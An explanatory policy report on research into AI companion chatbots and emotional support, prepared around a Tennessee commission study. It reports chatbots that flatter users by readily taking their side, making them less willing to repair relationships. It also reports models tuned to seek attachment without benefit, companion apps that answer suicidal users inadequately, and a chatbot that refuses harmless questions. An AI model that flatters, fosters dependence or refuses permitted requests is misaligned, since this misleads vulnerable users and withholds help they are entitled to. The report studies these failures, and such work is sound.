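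That schedule leaves 45 days between the December meeting and the deadline. The previous winter, the commission met on December 18 and then not until February 13, which would miss the deadline this time. As of December 5, TACIR does not appear to have published a draft of the report or any testimony from the summer panel, and it is unclear whether the panel met. No Tennessee chatbot bill for 2027 appears to be public.

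Virginia's legislature already has a report on companion chatbots from its permanent Joint Commission on Technology and Science. Kira Allmann, the commission's chief policy analyst, discussed the new report with Hendrix (2026) in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. TACIR's staff could save time by starting from that report, because they also have to cover ambulance services, cosmetology and public notices.

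### How many people use chatbots for support

TACIR's plan cites the Pew Research Center for the finding that roughly two-thirds of teenagers use AI, and RAND, a research organization, for the finding that about one in eight use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, and the polling company Gallup have asked more directly about companionship. 404 Media reported Gallup's results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

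| Survey | Sample | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21, February–March 2025 | Mental health advice from generative AI | 13% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | An AI companion, at least once | 72% |
| Common Sense Media | Same sample | An AI companion, at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Pew | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Any AI chatbot | 64% |
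| Pew | Same sample | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Gallup | More than 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, reported November 2026 | AI as a companion | 33% |
| Gallup | Same sample | Advice from AI | 68% |

RAND's sample included people up to age 21, not only teenagers as TACIR's summary implies. The share who had asked for advice was highest among those aged 18 to 21, at 22%, so it must have been below the overall 13% among younger people. Still, Pew's figure of 12% for ages 13 to 17 suggests that TACIR's "one in eight" is about right for teenagers. RAND estimated that 5.4 million young Americans had sought such advice. About 93% of them found it helpful, which measures satisfaction rather than health.

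Common Sense Media's 72% is harder to accept at face value because it is higher than the share of teenagers who told Pew, about five months later, that they used any chatbot. Common Sense's questionnaire described companions as digital friends or characters, but some teenagers may have counted ordinary assistants or a character they tried once for fun. Common Sense also found that a third of teenagers had used a companion for social interaction or relationships. That figure better measures the behavior that worried the Tennessee sponsors, and it happens to match Gallup's.

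Emotional use looks much smaller when measured by messages. Researchers at OpenAI and their academic colleagues estimated in September 2025 that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection. This is compatible with the surveys. A student who sends 200 messages about algebra and four about a breakup has used a chatbot for support, but only 2% of her messages are about the breakup. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users can be many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

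In Gallup's study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. The survey doesn't show whether using chatbots this way made them lonely or whether lonely people were more likely to do it. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most had friends besides software, but the figure gives little information about the other 7%.

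### Trials that found a benefit

Experiments can distinguish a chatbot's effects from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't, because researchers decide at random who gets it. The most impressive benefit so far comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College built by fine-tuning a language model on therapy conversations that they and other experts had written. Training it in Tennessee would have violated the original SB 1493 on almost any reading.

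The Dartmouth trial, published in 2025, gave 106 adults access to the chatbot Therabot for four weeks and put another 104 on a waiting list. All of them had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 6.1 points for those with Therabot and 2.6 for those on the waiting list. The university announced a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but people on the waiting list improved too, so the chatbot's contribution was closer to 3.5 points. That is still worthwhile, and the gap was about the same four weeks after the main period of use.

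Staff supervised the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer. The trial is good evidence for a carefully built, supervised chatbot but weak evidence for an unsupervised commercial companion. A waiting list is also easy to outperform, because people on it know they are getting nothing, and the comparison can't separate the effect of Therabot's sympathy from the effect of its exercises.

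Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested whether AI companions reduce loneliness. In one experiment, some participants talked briefly to an AI companion, while others talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. In another experiment, it reduced loneliness over a week of daily sessions. The effect depended more on whether people felt heard than on how well the chatbot performed otherwise. Making someone feel heard is a fair description of emotional support, so this result is directly relevant to the clause that the bill's critics objected to most.

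But feeling less lonely right after a conversation is a modest benefit, and a longer trial at the University of British Columbia was less encouraging. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues had about 300 first-year students spend a few minutes a day for two weeks in one of three ways: texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student they didn't know, or writing a short entry about their day. Texting the other student reduced loneliness, but texting the chatbot did no better than writing. New students are surrounded by possible friends, though, so the result might be different for someone like a housebound widower who has nobody to text.

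### Loneliness and attachment over several weeks

The experiment closest to the bill's concerns came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant liked.

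Participants who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but they tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The trial therefore gives a little support to the idea that "open-ended conversations", which the original bill singled out as a form of emotional support, encourage dependence, but it doesn't suggest that talking deliberately about feelings does. Compared with text, voice seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.

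News coverage focused on another finding, that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so, as with a survey, this finding can't show that heavier use caused these differences. Someone whose boyfriend left in the second week may have talked to ChatGPT for longer because she was lonely. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks was better or worse than not using it.

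Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, came closer to isolating warmth as a cause. In trials with more than 3,500 people, they altered a model's internal activity while it ran to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Some participants had one conversation, and others talked to it daily for a month. The relationship-seeking versions appealed to people and made them more attached, but a month of daily conversations brought no lasting improvement in their psychological or social health. Whether attachment without benefit counts as harm is partly a question of values. People also become attached to television series that do nothing for their health, and nobody proposes making it a crime to write them. The case for calling it harm is stronger if the attachment takes time away from other people or makes bad advice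 harder to reject.

In another British trial, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. About three-quarters of those who got advice later reported following it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, the advice group was no better off than the control group. The advice was rarely unsafe, but a model whose advice most people follow can do considerable harm when it is wrong.

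Evidence over longer periods is scarcer. Dunigan Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults repeatedly over a year. When people turned to chatbots for company more than usual, they tended to feel somewhat more isolated at the next survey, and when they felt more isolated, they tended to turn to chatbots more. Because the study compared each person with themselves at other times, fixed differences such as shyness can't explain the pattern, but a divorce or a lost job could have caused both the isolation and the chatbot use. Still, clinicians who worry about dependence would expect this two-way pattern.

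The clearest experimental evidence of harm concerns flattery. In a 2025 preprint, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot readily took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

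That last result undermines the satisfaction figures from surveys, since people may rate a chatbot as helpful because it agrees with them. It also suggests how a chatbot could push someone away from family without being trained to. If a teenager complains about her mother every night and the chatbot always agrees, she may stop confiding in her mother without being told to. But the experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, and nobody knows how many of those apologies would have happened.

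Taken together, the trials do not show that emotional support from chatbots is harmful in itself, but they also give little reason to think that a commercial companion makes people happier over months. The harm found in them comes from chatbots agreeing with users and from users becoming attached to chatbots, and a developer can reduce both without making a chatbot cold. Few of the strongest trials included minors, because parents and ethics boards are reluctant to let researchers assign them a companion at random. TACIR's staff will therefore have the least experimental evidence on minors, the group their study puts first.

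### How chatbots answer suicidal users

Tests of individual replies are simpler to run. In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinicians rate how risky a direct answer to each would be. They then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions, such as requests for statistics, and never directly answered the most dangerous ones.

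The problems arose with questions one step below the most dangerous, which ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also often refused to answer harmless questions, so its low rate doesn't simply make it the safest. A company could get a perfect safety score by having its chatbot refuse every question, which is roughly what critics feared developers would do under SB 1493.

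The apps that people use for company and therapy did worse. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues in Poland sent 29 chatbots, most of them mental health apps, a series of messages describing increasingly serious suicidal thoughts. Using criteria set in advance, the researchers rated 15 of the chatbots marginal, 14 inadequate, and none adequate. The chatbots often failed to give the right emergency number for the user's country, which matters a great deal in a crisis and is easy to fix.

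In October 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues published a study comparing how 25 chatbots responded to simulated teenagers in trouble, including one with suicidal thoughts. General assistants responded appropriately in about four-fifths of cases, and companion chatbots in about a fifth. This supports the sponsors' instinct that companion chatbots deserve special attention, although the original bill would have covered both kinds and would not have required either to respond appropriately in a crisis.

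In 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI had launched that January. When they described a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner with crisis information appeared. When they added normal laboratory results to the same description, the banner stopped appearing, although the results had no bearing on the danger. A review that used only the first description would have missed this failure.

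Developers have since replaced many of the models in these tests, so the percentages are better evidence about the methods than about today's chatbots. Most of the tests also used scripted messages and short exchanges. A real user may mention a plan indirectly after three hours of talk about something else, and the developers' own measurements suggest that safeguards fail most in long conversations. A good reply also doesn't prove that anyone was helped. Researchers can check whether a chatbot gave a hotline number, but they rarely learn whether the person called it.

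### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial can detect a common, moderate effect and still miss a rare, serious harm. If a harm happens to a share p of users, the chance that none of n participants experience it is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, that chance is 5% if p is about 3/n. Even if none of the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had come to serious harm, the result would have been compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 981, or about one in 330, over four weeks.

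Nobody knows how often chatbots contribute to deaths, but suppose they contributed to one a year for every 100,000 young people who asked them for advice. Among the 5.4 million young Americans in RAND's estimate, that would be 54 deaths a year. A trial would have to follow about 300,000 participants for a year to have a 95% chance of including one such death. It would have to be larger still to distinguish these deaths from those that would have happened anyway, and no ethics board would approve a study that waited for participants to die.

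The last difficulty also affects the lawsuits. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Among ten million chatbot users at average risk, about 1,400 would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some would leave troubling conversations. The number of suits is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. A single case can still provide good evidence of how a particular chatbot failed, because families have transcripts, which are far more detailed than survey answers. A court can decide whether a company was responsible for one death without knowing how chatbots affect the overall rate.

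Reports that chatbots have prevented suicides have the same limits. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Supporters of companion apps often cite this result, but the survey had no comparison group and could reach only people who were alive and still willing to talk about the app. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the students' reports as anecdotes while treating each lawsuit as proof, or the reverse.

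Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, including the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the medical records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, such as worsening delusions. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but it is surely an undercount, because the search could find chatbot use only if a psychiatrist had asked about it and written down the answer. The researchers also can't tell from the notes what would have happened to those patients without a chatbot.

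Better estimates would probably have to come from the companies, which know who talked to their chatbots, for how long and when the model changed. Comparisons between states may also help. After California's limits on children's chat time begin in July 2027, researchers could compare the change in emergency visits for self-harm there with the change in states that have no such limits. TACIR can't wait for those results, but it could recommend that Tennessee collect reports of serious incidents, as Yager's SB 2171 would have required, along with the number of people using each service. Without the number of users, a large company with a fairly safe chatbot would look worse than a small one with a dangerous chatbot.
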